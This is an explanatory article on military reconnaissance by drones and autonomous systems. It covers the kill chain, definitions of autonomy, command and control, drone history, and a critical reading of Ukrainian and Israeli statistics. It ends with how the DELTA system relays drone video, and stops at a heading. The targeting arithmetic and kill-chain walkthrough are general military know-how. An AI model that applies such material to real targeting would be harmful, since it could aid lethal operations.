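# Military reconnaissance by unmanned and autonomous systems, and what it means for command and control

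## What reconnaissance, autonomy and command mean

Military reconnaissance means finding out where an opponent is, what he is doing and what the ground around him is like. Until the twentieth century scouts did it on foot or on horseback, and aircrews later took over much of it. Armed forces now do a large share of it with unmanned systems, which are aircraft, vehicles and vessels with no person aboard. Officers sometimes put that share as high as 95 percent. A platoon leader and a general can watch the same live video from a drone, and software can mark a vehicle in that video before either of them notices it. Unmanned reconnaissance therefore affects command and control, which covers who directs a force, what he knows when he does so, and who answers for the result.

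### From a sighting to a strike

In EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Military reconnaissance*, the term covers information about an area's terrain and climate, and about the enemy's activity and order of battle, meaning which units the enemy has and how they are organised. Military texts usually group reconnaissance with intelligence and surveillance under the abbreviation ISR, and a single drone flight often serves all three.

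Commanders use reconnaissance to answer questions, such as whether a bridge still stands or whether a tank company has moved. In a doctrine manual from about 2017, since archived, the UK Ministry of Defence advises commanders to request information rather than a particular aircraft, because a flight already planned can often supply it. The ministry also considers an aircraft only an "asset" until people task it, analyse what it collects and send the result to whoever asked.

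Much of this information is used for attacks. Soldiers call the sequence from first sighting to damage check the kill chain, and US forces commonly divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a small drone flies along the edge of a wood and its operator finds a possible target, a straight line among the branches that could be the hull of an armoured vehicle. To fix the vehicle, he has to turn the sighting into coordinates accurate enough for artillery, and a small error in the camera's angle can spoil them. Over flat ground, a camera 100 metres up that points 10 degrees below the horizon looks at a spot about 567 metres ahead. If the true angle is 9 degrees, the spot is about 64 metres further on and the shells land in the wrong place. The operator also has to track the vehicle, keeping it in view in case it drives off. To target it, someone has to decide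 that it is hostile, that an attack is lawful and worth the ammunition, and which weapon to use. An artillery battery then engages the vehicle by firing at it. The drone stays overhead to assess the damage, showing whether the vehicle is burning or has only lost its camouflage net, in which case the battery may fire again.

Reconnaissance here covers finding, fixing, tracking and assessing. It also shapes the selection, since the officer who approves the attack may know only what the drone's picture shows about the vehicle. Being visible does not make the vehicle a target, and NATO's targeting doctrine records a disagreement about what does. The alliance counts as a target any area, object, person or group against which it could use a lethal or non-lethal capability for some effect. The United States counts only something that performs a function for the enemy and is being considered by US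 forces for engagement or other action. Under the US definition, someone must judge what the vehicle is doing for the enemy, because the camera shows only what it looks like.

The time between the first step and the last has shrunk greatly. In *Consolidating the Revolution*, Deptula (2017) uses a shorter chain of find, fix and finish, which could take many weeks in the Second World War. Aircrews flew film home, others developed and analysed it, planners arranged a raid, and another flight photographed the damage. He writes that an armed Predator, a US aircraft that could both watch and fire, did all of this in under ten minutes. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who ran that service's ISR staff, writes as an advocate. His figure applies to an aircraft already overhead, with a weapon aboard, permission to use it and no enemy able to shoot it down.

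### Unmanned, remotely piloted, autonomous

"Unmanned", "remotely piloted" and "autonomous" mean different things, though reports often use them interchangeably. An unmanned system has nobody aboard, and a remotely piloted one is steered by a person over a data link. "Autonomous" properly describes a task, such as holding a course or detecting a vehicle, that a system performs without human input during the task. An airliner on autopilot therefore has an autonomous function even though it carries a full crew, while a quadcopter that a soldier steers by hand using video goggles is unmanned but has very little autonomy. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) accordingly applied to autonomous functions in "manned and unmanned platforms".

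Official definitions of unmanned aircraft differ. The UK Ministry of Defence defines an unmanned aircraft as one that people operate remotely and normally recover, which excludes cruise missiles. The American definition it cites for comparison also includes aircraft that fly without remote control. NATO calls an aircraft remotely piloted only if its pilot has trained and qualified to the same standard as a pilot who flies from a cockpit.

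Some of this vocabulary was also meant to persuade. The British adopted "remotely piloted" in 2011 to stress that humans take part in every critical decision of a mission. According to Deptula, the US Air Force chose its term for a similar reason, because people heard "unmanned" and concluded that the aircraft ran themselves, while "drone" in military speech meant a flying target. Both services had a sceptical public to win over, but the term was accurate, because a Predator or a Reaper (its larger successor) needed a pilot, sensor operators and many other people on the ground.

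The distinction between automated and autonomous systems is the hardest to draw. In the British scheme, an automated system follows prewritten rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands a higher-level intent and chooses among courses of action, and its individual choices may be unpredictable. This definition was so demanding that the ministry could say no fully autonomous weapon existed, and it warned its officers that manufacturers often call merely automated products autonomous. Detection software built by machine learning fits neither definition. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, so its output is hard to predict, but it does not understand intent. The looser sense of "autonomous function", a task done without human input at the time, avoids this problem because it applies however sophisticated the software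 is. British usage has also changed. The Royal Air Force's later *RAF Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* describes "uncrewed" systems advancing towards autonomous ones.

On an ordinary mission like the earlier flight to the tree line, the operator and the software might share the work as follows.

| Function | On this flight | With more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | The autopilot keeps the drone level and at a set height; the operator launches and lands it | The drone also takes off and lands by itself |
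| Navigating | The operator draws a route on a map and the drone follows it | Software picks the route and changes it on the way |
| Detecting | Software draws a box round a shape; the operator decides whether it is a vehicle | Software labels the shape a tank while nobody is watching |
| Reporting | The operator reads the coordinates over the radio | Software puts the coordinates on a map that other units share |

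Whether a drone is autonomous therefore has four answers, which can change during flight. If the radio link fails, most military drones start what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a lost-link procedure, in which they circle or climb to regain the signal, or fly home. During this procedure the drone navigates by itself, although the operator was steering it a moment earlier.

These functions do not matter equally to a commander. Automatic landing saves the operator some work, but software that detects objects and reports them changes what the commander believes about the battlefield. It can do so even on an aircraft that a human steers for the whole flight. Specialists call this software automatic target recognition when it marks and classifies military objects.

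Public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject. The 2012 US directive, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. A drone that only finds and reports a vehicle falls outside the US definition, no matter how much of the search its software does. So does a decision support system, which sorts information or proposes options to a person but releases no weapon. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticism of one kind of military system often does not apply to another, and that anyone who debates these systems should name the exact system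 and its task. This is sound advice for reconnaissance, because a system that mistakes a tractor for a tank and passes the error on raises different objections from one that fires a weapon.

### Command and control

Command and control is a designated commander's authority over the forces assigned to him, together with the people, procedures and networks he uses to exercise it. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) adds that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. If a lieutenant uses delegated authority to shell the wrong vehicle, he is accountable to his commander, who remains responsible for what the lieutenant did.

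Under mission command, a commander states the aim and the limits and leaves the method to his subordinates. Prussian officers developed the idea after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena, and the German army wrote it into its drill regulation of 1888. The reason was that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and opportunities passed before an order could arrive. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, added that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's jobs and soon has more of them than he can do.

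In centralised control, headquarters decides how to achieve the aim as well as what the aim is. Under mission command, a battalion commander might tell his companies to stop enemy armour from leaving the wood before dawn and to fire nothing within 300 metres of the village. The company commander whose drone finds the vehicle at the tree line then decides whether to attack it. Under centralised control, he reports the sighting and waits while headquarters compares it with others, checks that no friendly patrol is near and allots the shells. This takes minutes, during which the vehicle may leave. But headquarters can take into account things the company commander could not have known, such as that the brigade has forty rounds left and also has a rocket launcher to deal with.

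The U.S. Army favours mission command but does not consider it right for every situation. It accepts tighter control when several units must act in close sequence, such as when crossing a river or breaching an obstacle, and looser control in a pursuit. Commanders should also weigh the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity of the situation, how much they trust their subordinates, and how well they have trained them.

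Command also depends on who controls the aircraft. In the British forces the UK Ministry of Defence described, platoons and companies flew the tiny Black Hornet themselves, and the hand-launched Desert Hawk went to the units it supported. Reapers were few and in heavy demand, so the joint commander and his air commander rationed them. Deptula wants the theatre's air commander, rather than individual units, to control every American aircraft of the Predator's class and above. That would let one headquarters move scarce aircraft to where they matter most, and it would also put the Army's larger drones under a commander who is usually an Air Force officer.

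Live video complicates the old Prussian argument, which depended on the man at the front seeing more than the man at the rear. With a drone overhead, headquarters may see the tree line better than the platoon lying in front of it.

### How the crews left the aircraft

The United States flew unmanned aircraft in large numbers during the Vietnam War, chiefly to gather intelligence on North Vietnamese air defences. *Defending the Sky* (Tovy, 2024) traces Israel's use of them to Shabtai Brill, an Israeli intelligence officer who thought of putting cameras on model aeroplanes while visiting a hobby shop in the United States. His directorate began trials in 1969 with flights to photograph Egyptian and Jordanian outposts. Egyptian missiles were shooting down Israeli jets at the time, and the air force wanted to get pictures without risking pilots. It formed Squadron 200 and bought American Firebee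 drones. Israel's first documented use of unmanned aircraft dates from 1971.

The war of October 1973 showed how much an attack on mobile targets depends on knowing where they are now. On the second day, the Israeli air force tried to destroy the Syrian missile batteries on the Golan Heights. Squadron 200 launched decoy drones and the Syrians fired at them, but the decoys had gone too early, and no attack followed while the launchers were reloading. The strike crews also had old information about where the mobile batteries were. The Israelis hit two fixed batteries and no mobile ones, and lost six Phantoms.

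By June 1982 Israel had two drone models of its own, the Mastiff and the Scout, which had been watching the Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Beqaa Valley since the previous summer. Decoys again drew Syrian fire, and this time Israeli pilots launched missiles that homed in on the radars as they switched on. The drones sent back live pictures of the damage, so the air force repeated an attack only where a battery had survived. They also spotted Syrian fighters taking off. In three days Israel destroyed 30 batteries and some 85 aircraft, and lost two aircraft to ground fire. Tovy credits jamming, ground fire, radar aircraft and fighters as well as the drones, and judges that no single component was decisive.

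The United States expanded its unmanned fleet after the attacks of September 2001. In April 2001 the Pentagon had 90 unmanned aircraft and expected to have 290 by 2010. Deptula puts the actual number at the end of 2010 above 7,000. Most were small machines that soldiers used to see over the next hill, while about 275 were full-sized aircraft such as the Predator, the Reaper and the high-flying Global Hawk. Crews operated the large aircraft from the ground. A small team near the war zone handled launch and landing, and another crew, perhaps in Nevada, flew the mission by satellite. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that it tasked more than 80 percent of its Reaper missions for reconnaissance and surveillance rather than strikes, although these aircraft became famous for their missiles.

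According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISR Explosion* (2017), the Pentagon reported in March 2008 that commanders still wanted four times as much surveillance as it could supply. In April 2012 the Air Force announced that its capacity had grown by more than 4,000 percent in ten years, and that it was flying 1,500 hours of airborne ISR and producing 1,000 hours of video every day. With one viewer per stream working eight-hour shifts, watching that video would take 125 people a day.

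The 1,500 hours cover aircraft both with and without crews, and the Air Force did not separate the two, though writers sometimes treat the total as a drone figure. A single squadron of crewed aircraft accounted for roughly a tenth of it. That squadron, at Bagram in Afghanistan, flew the MC-12W Liberty, a turboprop with four people aboard, for about 50,000 hours in the year to September 2012, or some 137 hours a day.

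## How much reconnaissance unmanned systems do

The share of reconnaissance that drones do depends on whether one counts flights, hours in the air, or sightings that led to a decision. Most published figures count flights or hours, but commanders care more about such sightings. None of the figures below covers all of an armed force's reconnaissance, and several of the best-known ones concern strikes.

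### One day, five shares

Suppose a division spends a day looking for its enemy. Its drones fly for 120 hours and its crewed aircraft for 30, so drones do 80 percent of the reconnaissance by flight time. If the drones are small quadcopters that land every half hour for a new battery, they make 240 flights. The crewed aircraft make six five-hour flights, so drones do 98 percent of the reconnaissance by number of flights.

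In the evening the staff lists the 100 sightings that led to a decision, such as firing a gun or moving a company. Drones supplied 55 of them, so they did 55 percent of the reconnaissance when it is measured by use. Intercepted radio signals, satellites and foot patrols supplied the other 45, and the crewed aircraft, which had watched a quiet stretch of border, supplied none.

Suppose also that 40 of the 100 sightings were of infantry near the front line and that drones made 38 of those. The division's drone commander can truthfully say that drones made 95 percent of the infantry sightings. The other 60 sightings were of guns, depots and headquarters further back, and drones made only 17 of them, or 28 percent.

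All five figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. An officer who trains crews and orders spare parts needs the 80 percent figure. A general considering whether he can do without patrols needs the 55 percent figure, and the 95 percent figure would badly mislead him.

### What officers and officials have reported

Two Ukrainian battalion commanders have given figures for detection by unmanned systems. Mykhailo Trach, who leads the drone battalion of the 30th Mechanized Brigade, gave his to the broadcaster 24 Канал. Illia Mashyna of the 431st Unmanned Aerial Systems Battalion gave his on Ukrainian Radio, and Ukrinform reported his remarks in *Unmanned Systems Battalion commander*. Robert Brovdi, commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, publishes flight counts for a grouping that began with 12 units in June 2025. The Israeli figures come from air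 force officers, an unnamed military official and an arms manufacturer.

| Speaker | Date | Force | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trach, battalion commander | March 2026 | Ukraine, 30th Mechanized Brigade | Up to 95% | Detections of enemy infantry |
| Mashyna, battalion commander | 2026 | Ukraine, 431st Battalion | 80% | "Detection and destruction" of the enemy |
| Brovdi, branch commander | September 2025 | Ukraine, Unmanned Systems Forces | 51% | The force's own drone flights that were reconnaissance |
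| Brovdi | December 2026 | Ukraine, Unmanned Systems Forces | 39% | The same, for September to November 2026 |
| Iakovenko, company founder | June 2023 | Ukraine, drones in general | 95% | Drone operations that were reconnaissance |
| Shifroni, brigadier general | November 2018 | Israeli Air Force | Two-thirds | Operational flights |
| "Lt. Col. S.", squadron commander | 2019 | Israeli Air Force | 78%, then 80% | Operational flight hours in 2018 and 2019 |
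| Unnamed senior official | 2023 | Israeli Air Force | Over 75% | Flight hours |
| Bettesh, Elbit Systems | November 2025 | Israeli forces, June 2025 war | About 70% | Flight hours |

Only Trach's figure is about reconnaissance alone, giving drones' share of detections by all means. It is an upper limit ("up to") and covers only infantry. He credited "aerial reconnaissance", which almost everywhere at the front means drones. The interview doesn't give a period or a number of detections, or indicate that anyone counted them.

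This is believable as an officer's impression. A soldier from Artan, a special unit of Ukrainian military intelligence, gives a similar account in Новини.LIVE's *Безпілотники замість піших рейдів*. He says scouts used to creep up to the enemy on foot, but drones now do practically all of that work. He recalls a 14-man patrol in 2022 that walked into a machine-gun nest in a wood, which a small drone flying between the trees might have shown them. But infantrymen still often serve as observers, hiding in twos and threes in small dugouts and calling in drones when they see a target, according to *Всередині кіл-зони*, a summary of Reuters reporting by Головне в Україні.

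A share of detections also leaves out the soldiers nobody detected. Russian soldiers use fog and low cloud to get through gaps in the Ukrainian line, and the same summary describes how one man may wait in an empty building while others join him, until there are five ten days later. If a brigade detects 100 soldiers, 95 of them by drone, and another 50 get past unseen, its drones have found 95 of 150, or 63 percent. A brigade could not know at the time how many soldiers it had missed.

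Mashyna's 80 percent figure combines detections and kills, so it doesn't show drones' share of either. Drones might make nearly all the detections and far fewer of the kills. Ukrinform left detections out of its headline, writing that drones "eliminate 80% of occupiers". In the same broadcast, Mashyna said his crews could no longer carry out in-depth reconnaissance as easily as before.

### What the Ukrainian flight counts measure

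Brovdi's figures come from records, so they are more exact, but they cover only drone flights. His grouping made 402,832 combat flights in its first 100 days, according to Gwara Media's *Joint Unmanned Systems Forces group destroyed or damaged over 75,000 Russian targets*. Of these, 205,122 were for reconnaissance and 197,710 were attacks. The count shows how the force divided its drone flights between the two tasks, but not what share of the targets were found by drones rather than by patrols or satellites.

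A year later, in the three months to November 2026, the force flew about 274,850 reconnaissance missions and 435,700 strike missions, according to LB.ua's *Сили безпілотних систем з вересня уразили майже 188 тисяч цілей* (2026). The reconnaissance share had fallen from 51 to 39 percent, even though reconnaissance missions had risen from 2,050 a day in the first 100 days to about 3,000. Strike missions had grown faster, from just under 2,000 a day to almost 4,800.

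The split also depends on how often strike drones miss. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, single-use aircraft that a pilot steers into the target through video goggles. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites a report by RUSI, a London defence institute, that 60 to 80 percent of FPV drones fail to reach their targets. Brovdi's crews flew about 2.3 strike missions for every target they hit in autumn 2026. If jamming doubled that number, the reconnaissance share would drop sharply even if crews did the same amount of reconnaissance.

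Not all reconnaissance missions look for something new, either. A mission count gives a three-hour survey of new ground the same weight as a short flight to see whether a truck is burning. In *От одиночных бортов к системе*, Люков lists the other jobs: rechecking objects that an earlier flight found, confirming that a strike hit, relaying radio signals and marking targets for strike drones. He heads the unmanned technology department of the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army.

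Valeriy Iakovenko, founder of the company DroneUA, said in UkraineWorld's *On the Importance of Drones on the Battlefield* (June 2023) that reconnaissance made up 95 percent of drone operations, and that strikes had risen from under 1 percent of missions at the start of the full-scale war to 3 or 4 percent. The 95 percent figure doesn't show how much of all reconnaissance drones did, though people sometimes read it that way. An army with only ten drones could use all ten for scouting and still depend on patrols for nearly everything it knew.

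Together, Iakovenko's and Brovdi's numbers suggest that in about three years Ukraine went from using its drones almost entirely for reconnaissance to using them for attacks more than half the time. The shift towards attacks is probably real, since FPV drones became common in those years. Its size is less certain, because Iakovenko was estimating for the whole country and Brovdi counts one force that specialises in strikes.

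### What the Israeli flight hours measure

Israeli officers have quoted drones' share of flight hours for years, and the figures are fairly steady, but journalists have been less careful about which hours are counted. In Breaking Defense's *Drones Now Dominate Israeli Flying Operations*, the commander of a squadron of Heron TPs, Israel's largest drones, says drones fly 80 percent of "operational flight hours". The article's opening sentence gives the figure as more than 80 percent of all the air force's hours. Operational hours presumably exclude training, which makes up much of a fighter pilot's flying, so drones' share of all hours would be lower.

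Brigadier General Nimrod Shifroni told a conference in November 2018 that unmanned aircraft made two-thirds of operational flights (Arkin, 2018, *Every IDF Ground Unit Operates With Aerial Escort*). The squadron commander put their share of flight hours that year at 78 percent. Both figures can be right, because drones stay up longer. If they cover the same flying, an average drone flight lasted about 1.8 times as long as a crewed one. In the same article, Shifroni also says that each drone flies about 1,000 hours a week, which is impossible because a week has only 168 hours. He may have meant a squadron, or the magazine may have misheard him.

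Drones' share of an operation can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in flight hours or strikes, because a drone may circle for a day and fire only once. In May 2023, Israeli forces attacked the group Islamic Jihad in Gaza 422 times in five days. Drones carried out 115 of the strikes, about 27 percent, and spent over 4,000 hours above the territory, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is an average of about 33 drones in the air at a time.

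Flight hours also include travel to and from the target. A Heron TP has a top speed of about 407 kilometres an hour (220 knots), so a round trip to a target 1,500 kilometres away takes at least 7.4 hours. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 3.3. Long distances therefore raise the drones' share of flight hours without adding any time over the target. This matters for the war with Iran in June 2025, in which drones flew about 70 percent of the hours, according to Amir Bettesh, a vice president of Elbit Systems. He gave the figure at a trade conference, as reported in Iran International's *Drones helped locate Iran missile launchers during June war, Israeli firm says* (2025). An Israeli colonel who heads the air force's drone and intelligence department later told The Jerusalem Post that drones made around 500 attacks in Iran, about half of all air attacks there.

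The drop from 80 to 70 percent does not show that Israel relied less on drones in that war, because its fighters were flying long combat missions, which enlarged the total. The percentages also don't measure how much the drones contributed to reconnaissance. Bettesh said that his company's Hermes 900 helped locate dozens of hidden missile launchers, but calculating its share would require knowing how many launchers Israel found altogether and how many were first found by satellites, intercepts or agents.

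### American, Russian and Chinese figures

Drones flew at most about 90 percent of the US Air Force's 1,500 daily surveillance hours in 2012. That estimate excludes only the hours flown by the crewed Liberty squadron, and the true share was lower because the Air Force had other crewed reconnaissance aircraft. The figure is 14 years old and dates from before cheap quadcopters became a standard infantry tool.

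Russia's best-known figure is for attacks. Defence minister Andrey Belousov said in September 2025 that unmanned aircraft were involved in 80 percent of fire missions in Ukraine, according to the state news agency TASS. China Daily (2025) reported his figure as "up to 80 percent", a weaker claim. Илюхин (2026), in *Белоусов рассказал об эффективности войск беспилотных систем*, quotes the minister citing one of Russia's drone data systems as evidence that the new drone troops use their aircraft about three times as effectively as ordinary crews. But the share of Russian reconnaissance done by unmanned systems does not appear to be public.

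The comparison has no current figure for the share of American reconnaissance done by drones, and no figure at all for China. These gaps are not evidence that American or Chinese forces scout with drones less than Ukrainian or Israeli forces do.

### Strike figures that pass for reconnaissance figures

Most of the high percentages from Ukraine describe attacks. They vary a good deal, partly because each speaker counts something else.

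| Speaker | Date | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrskyi, commander-in-chief | December 2025 | Around 60% | Strikes on frontline Russian targets |
| National Security and Defense Council | January 2026 | 60% | Russian army losses, from FPV drones alone |
| Zelenskyy, president | January 2026 | More than 80% | Enemy targets destroyed |
| Fedorov, then defence minister | June 2026 | Over 90% | Hits on the enemy |
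| Fedorov, by then out of office | July 2026 | About 95% | Russian losses along the front line |
| Brovdi, branch commander | September 2026 | 85% | Battlefield targets hit |

The share has certainly grown. The French research institute IFRI estimates that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and 80 percent in 2025, according to Фокус's *Втрати від дронів зросли з 10% до 80%*. But growth cannot explain the gap between the 60 percent Oleksandr Syrskyi gave in Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) and the 80 percent on the website of the President of Ukraine (2026), because only seven weeks separate them. The later figures don't fit growth either. Brovdi's 85 percent, which LB.ua took from an interview with a British newspaper, is lower than the figure Mykhailo Fedorov had claimed in the summer.

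Part of the answer may lie in how hits are recorded. The Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Such a count probably favours drones over artillery, because a drone carries a camera that records its own hit, while a shell that lands where nobody is filming may kill just as many people and leave no record. Syrskyi's figure is for strikes, and he attributes the remaining 40 percent of "fire damage" to artillery, according to The Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) also gives 60 percent, but the match is a coincidence, because the Council's figure covers only FPV drones and leaves out bombers and other types.

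None of these numbers measures drones' share of reconnaissance. When an infantryman sees a Russian soldier and calls in an FPV drone, the attack counts as a drone strike even though a person found the target. A gun destroyed by howitzers counts as an artillery strike even if a quadcopter found it. Suppose that drones make 60 of 100 strikes and artillery 40, that infantry spotted 15 of the drones' targets, and that drones spotted 30 of the artillery's. Drones then found 75 of the 100 targets. With more observers on the ground and fewer quadcopters spotting for the artillery, drones could still make 60 of the strikes but find only 50 of the targets.

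The figure of 95 percent is especially easy to misread because people quote it for so many things, and only Trach uses it for drones' share of detection. Fedorov gave it to the New York Times as drones' share of Russian losses, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*. By September it had become their share of battlefield strikes in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Brovdi says his force spends 95 percent of its effort close to the front rather than on deep strikes. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine uses over 95% of domestically made drones at front line*, a defence official used the figure for the proportion of front-line drones that come from Ukrainian makers. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claims in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppresses up to 95 percent of enemy drones by electronic warfare. At the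 conference where Bettesh spoke, another Israeli executive predicted that drones would do 90 to 95 percent of the flying in future air wars.

### Who gains from a high figure

Nearly everyone who quotes these shares commands drones, sells them or pays for them. Bettesh markets the aircraft whose record he described, and Iakovenko founded a drone company. The Ukrainian government approved a scheme for controlled arms exports in mid-2026 and was negotiating drone agreements with foreign partners when Fedorov made his statements. These interests give the speakers a reason to choose the denominator that produces the most impressive share, though they don't make the numbers false.

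Brovdi wants his force to grow from 2.2 to 5 percent of Ukraine's military personnel. He argues that a force of that size could cover the whole front and account for over half of all verified hits, and he has promised to resign if it falls short (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*). In May 2026 the force stood at 2.5 percent, and he was still asking for 5. His units also have a quota of at least 30 percent of their hits on people. Інше ТВ's *Пʼятий місяць армія РФ воює в мінус* (2026) reports that the figure after 11 months was 29.59 percent.

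A unit earns points for each confirmed hit and exchanges them for drones, jammers and spare parts, as Fedorov explained in Censor.NET's *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026). This encourages crews to film and report hits, but gives them less reason to record a detection that led to another unit's shelling or to no attack. Люков complains that money for reconnaissance drones is also much harder to raise than money for strike drones or interceptors, because reconnaissance seldom makes a spectacular video. These rewards and donations may be why there are so many more figures for strikes than for reconnaissance.

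Brovdi says that his force verifies its results in DELTA, Ukraine's digital battlefield system, which combines maps, drone video, target lists and mission records. Invented hits would have to pass that check. Comparisons based on the counts deserve more suspicion than the counts themselves. In his 100-day report, Brovdi claimed 76,859 targets, an increase of 804.7 percent on the previous 100 days, which implies an earlier total of about 8,500. In April and May 2025 the seven original units of his force hit around 2,600 targets a month, according to LB.ua's *Бровді* (2025). The five units that joined them in June had been hitting about another 10,000 a month. The earlier total of 8,500 matches the rate of the original seven alone. Compared with the earlier work of all 12 units, the increase is still large, at roughly 80 percent.

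Syrskyi said the force raised its share of effective fire damage from 4 to 33 percent. This claim seems to have the same flaw, because the 12 units together already accounted for 21 percent of targets in May 2025, before the merger.

Copying errors add to this. LB.ua gave the force's missions for autumn 2026 as "over 710", omitting "thousand", while UA.News' *SBS zlikwidowało tej jesieni ponad 50 tysięcy okupantów* (2026) gives the full figure of 710,564.

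### Whether local figures generalise

Brovdi's flight log is the best record of the group, but it covers an unusual force. In June 2025, DELTA's system for verifying hits included 517 units. Twelve were his, and six of those ranked among the top 13 in the country. Well-supplied specialists with a quota for hits probably fly a different mix of missions from a brigade's own drone crews, who may spend more time watching the ground in front of their infantry. According to Syrskyi, drones from all Ukrainian units flew over 304,000 missions in November 2025, and a breakdown of that total would be far more representative. The log also has a gap at the start, because the force introduced unified reporting on 1 July 2025, 20 days into the first 100 days.

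The battalion commanders' estimates apply to a narrow strip of land near the front line. In autumn 2026 Brovdi's crews hit their targets at an average depth of 3.55 kilometres, and Trach's infantry detections would mostly occur in the same zone. Small drones are plentiful there, and the enemy has to move on foot or by motorcycle. Fewer drones can reach targets further back, and more of those targets are hard to detect with a camera, such as a headquarters in a cellar. The share could therefore be 95 percent for infantry near the line and much lower for the army as a whole, as in the invented division. We can infer almost nothing from these estimates about a war at sea or between two air forces.

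A military staff could measure the actual share of reconnaissance that unmanned systems do. At least one Ukrainian drone battalion already records and analyses every flight and all the assets and ammunition it uses, according to 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion* (2026). Pilots and command posts enter the targets they find into DELTA, according to a manufacturer quoted in РБК-Украина's *"Глаза" разведки*. The staff would have to add reports from patrols, radio intercepts and satellites to the same list, remove duplicates, and note which entries led to a decision. Duplicates would be difficult to handle. If operators send a drone to a wood because of a radio intercept and the drone finds a tank, both sources contributed, and the measured share would depend on how the staff chose to divide the credit.

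### The autonomous share

People steer most of the aircraft counted in these figures, so none of the figures measures how much reconnaissance is autonomous. Fedorov describes the present stage of the war as remote piloting and places autonomous attack systems in the next stage.

Accounts of daily work suggest that people still do most of the observation. A project manager at the drone maker TAF Industries describes this work in РБК-Україна's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*. Experienced crews fly over the same area for months and compare what they see with the previous flight, looking for new tracks or freshly dug earth. Analysts at the command post then watch the video again. Software highlights shapes that resemble vehicles or camouflaged positions, and he calls it a safety net for tired operators. Because his company sells drones,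 he has no obvious reason to play down their software.

Bondar (2026) identified 705 components relevant to artificial intelligence, including processors, memory units and sensors, in recovered Russian unmanned systems, and traced many of them to American companies. These components show what a drone might be able to run, but not how often its software detected anything or whether the software was switched on.

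Any measure of autonomy would have to specify which function it covers. The Heron TP taxis, takes off and lands automatically, so all its flights are autonomous if the measure covers those functions, even though a mission commander and a payload operator direct it in between. Detection is harder to attribute because software and operators can notice the same thing. Suppose the invented division's software marked 20 of the 55 sightings its drones supplied, and the operators had already noticed 12 of those 20. The software then took part in 36 percent of the drone sightings and made 8 of them, or 15 percent, first.

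## How a drone's picture becomes a commander's information

A drone's video helps a commander only after someone has identified what it shows, located it, and told a person who can act on it. In Ukraine most of this work runs through the digital battlefield system DELTA. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered all levels of the armed forces to use it. DELTA's linked programs include a shared digital map, Vezha for video, Avengers for detecting vehicles, Target Hub for assigning targets, and Mission Control for planning and reporting missions.

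Suppose that in autumn 2026 a Ukrainian crew finds the armoured vehicle from the earlier example, half hidden at the edge of a wood. People and software would divide the work roughly like this.

| Step | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Choose the area; enter the drone type, route and mission | Stores the plan in Mission Control |
| Flight | Launch the drone and decide what to look at | Holds the course and estimates the drone's position without satellites |
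| Video link | Set up the ground station | Encrypts the video; on some drones, changes frequency when the enemy jams one |
| Detection | Watch, zoom in and decide what the object is | Ranks the streams and highlights possible vehicles |
| Location | Compare the result with landmarks | Calculates coordinates |
| Shared map | Log the object and describe it | Displays it to other users |
| Assignment | Pick a unit and give the order | Shows which units can reach the target |
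| Check of the result | Film the target again, report, review the video | Stores the report and compiles statistics |

### Tasking, flight and video

Headquarters might send the crew to this wood because of an intercepted radio call. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, says in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that his teams respond to objectives from headquarters and also propose targets themselves. The crew then enters its drone type, route and mission in the Mission Control module, according to *Over 150,000 digital reports* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Crews also use the module to avoid friendly fire, according to Stepanenko (2025) in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation.

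The choice of drone depends mainly on distance. Most quadcopters work within about 10 kilometres of the front line. Manufacturers told РБК-Украина in October 2026 that a winged reconnaissance drone now needs a range of at least 50 to 70 kilometres and a flight time of two and a half to three hours. A quadcopter can hover in front of the tree line, while a winged drone has to keep circling, so a stabilised mount keeps its camera on the same spot. Jamming stops satellite navigation from working at the front, so these drones navigate by radio beacons or by optical navigation, in which software compares the ground below with stored images.

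The video link has changed more than the aircraft. Early in 2022, Volkov's crews recorded their flights on memory cards and sometimes carried the cards to a computer. They now stream live video through Starlink satellite terminals. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports more than 75,000 video streams a day. If the average stream lasted 20 minutes, that would be 25,000 hours of video a day, or 25 times what the US Air Force produced daily in 2012. Watching each day's video once would take 3,125 people working eight-hour shifts.

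### Finding the vehicle in the video

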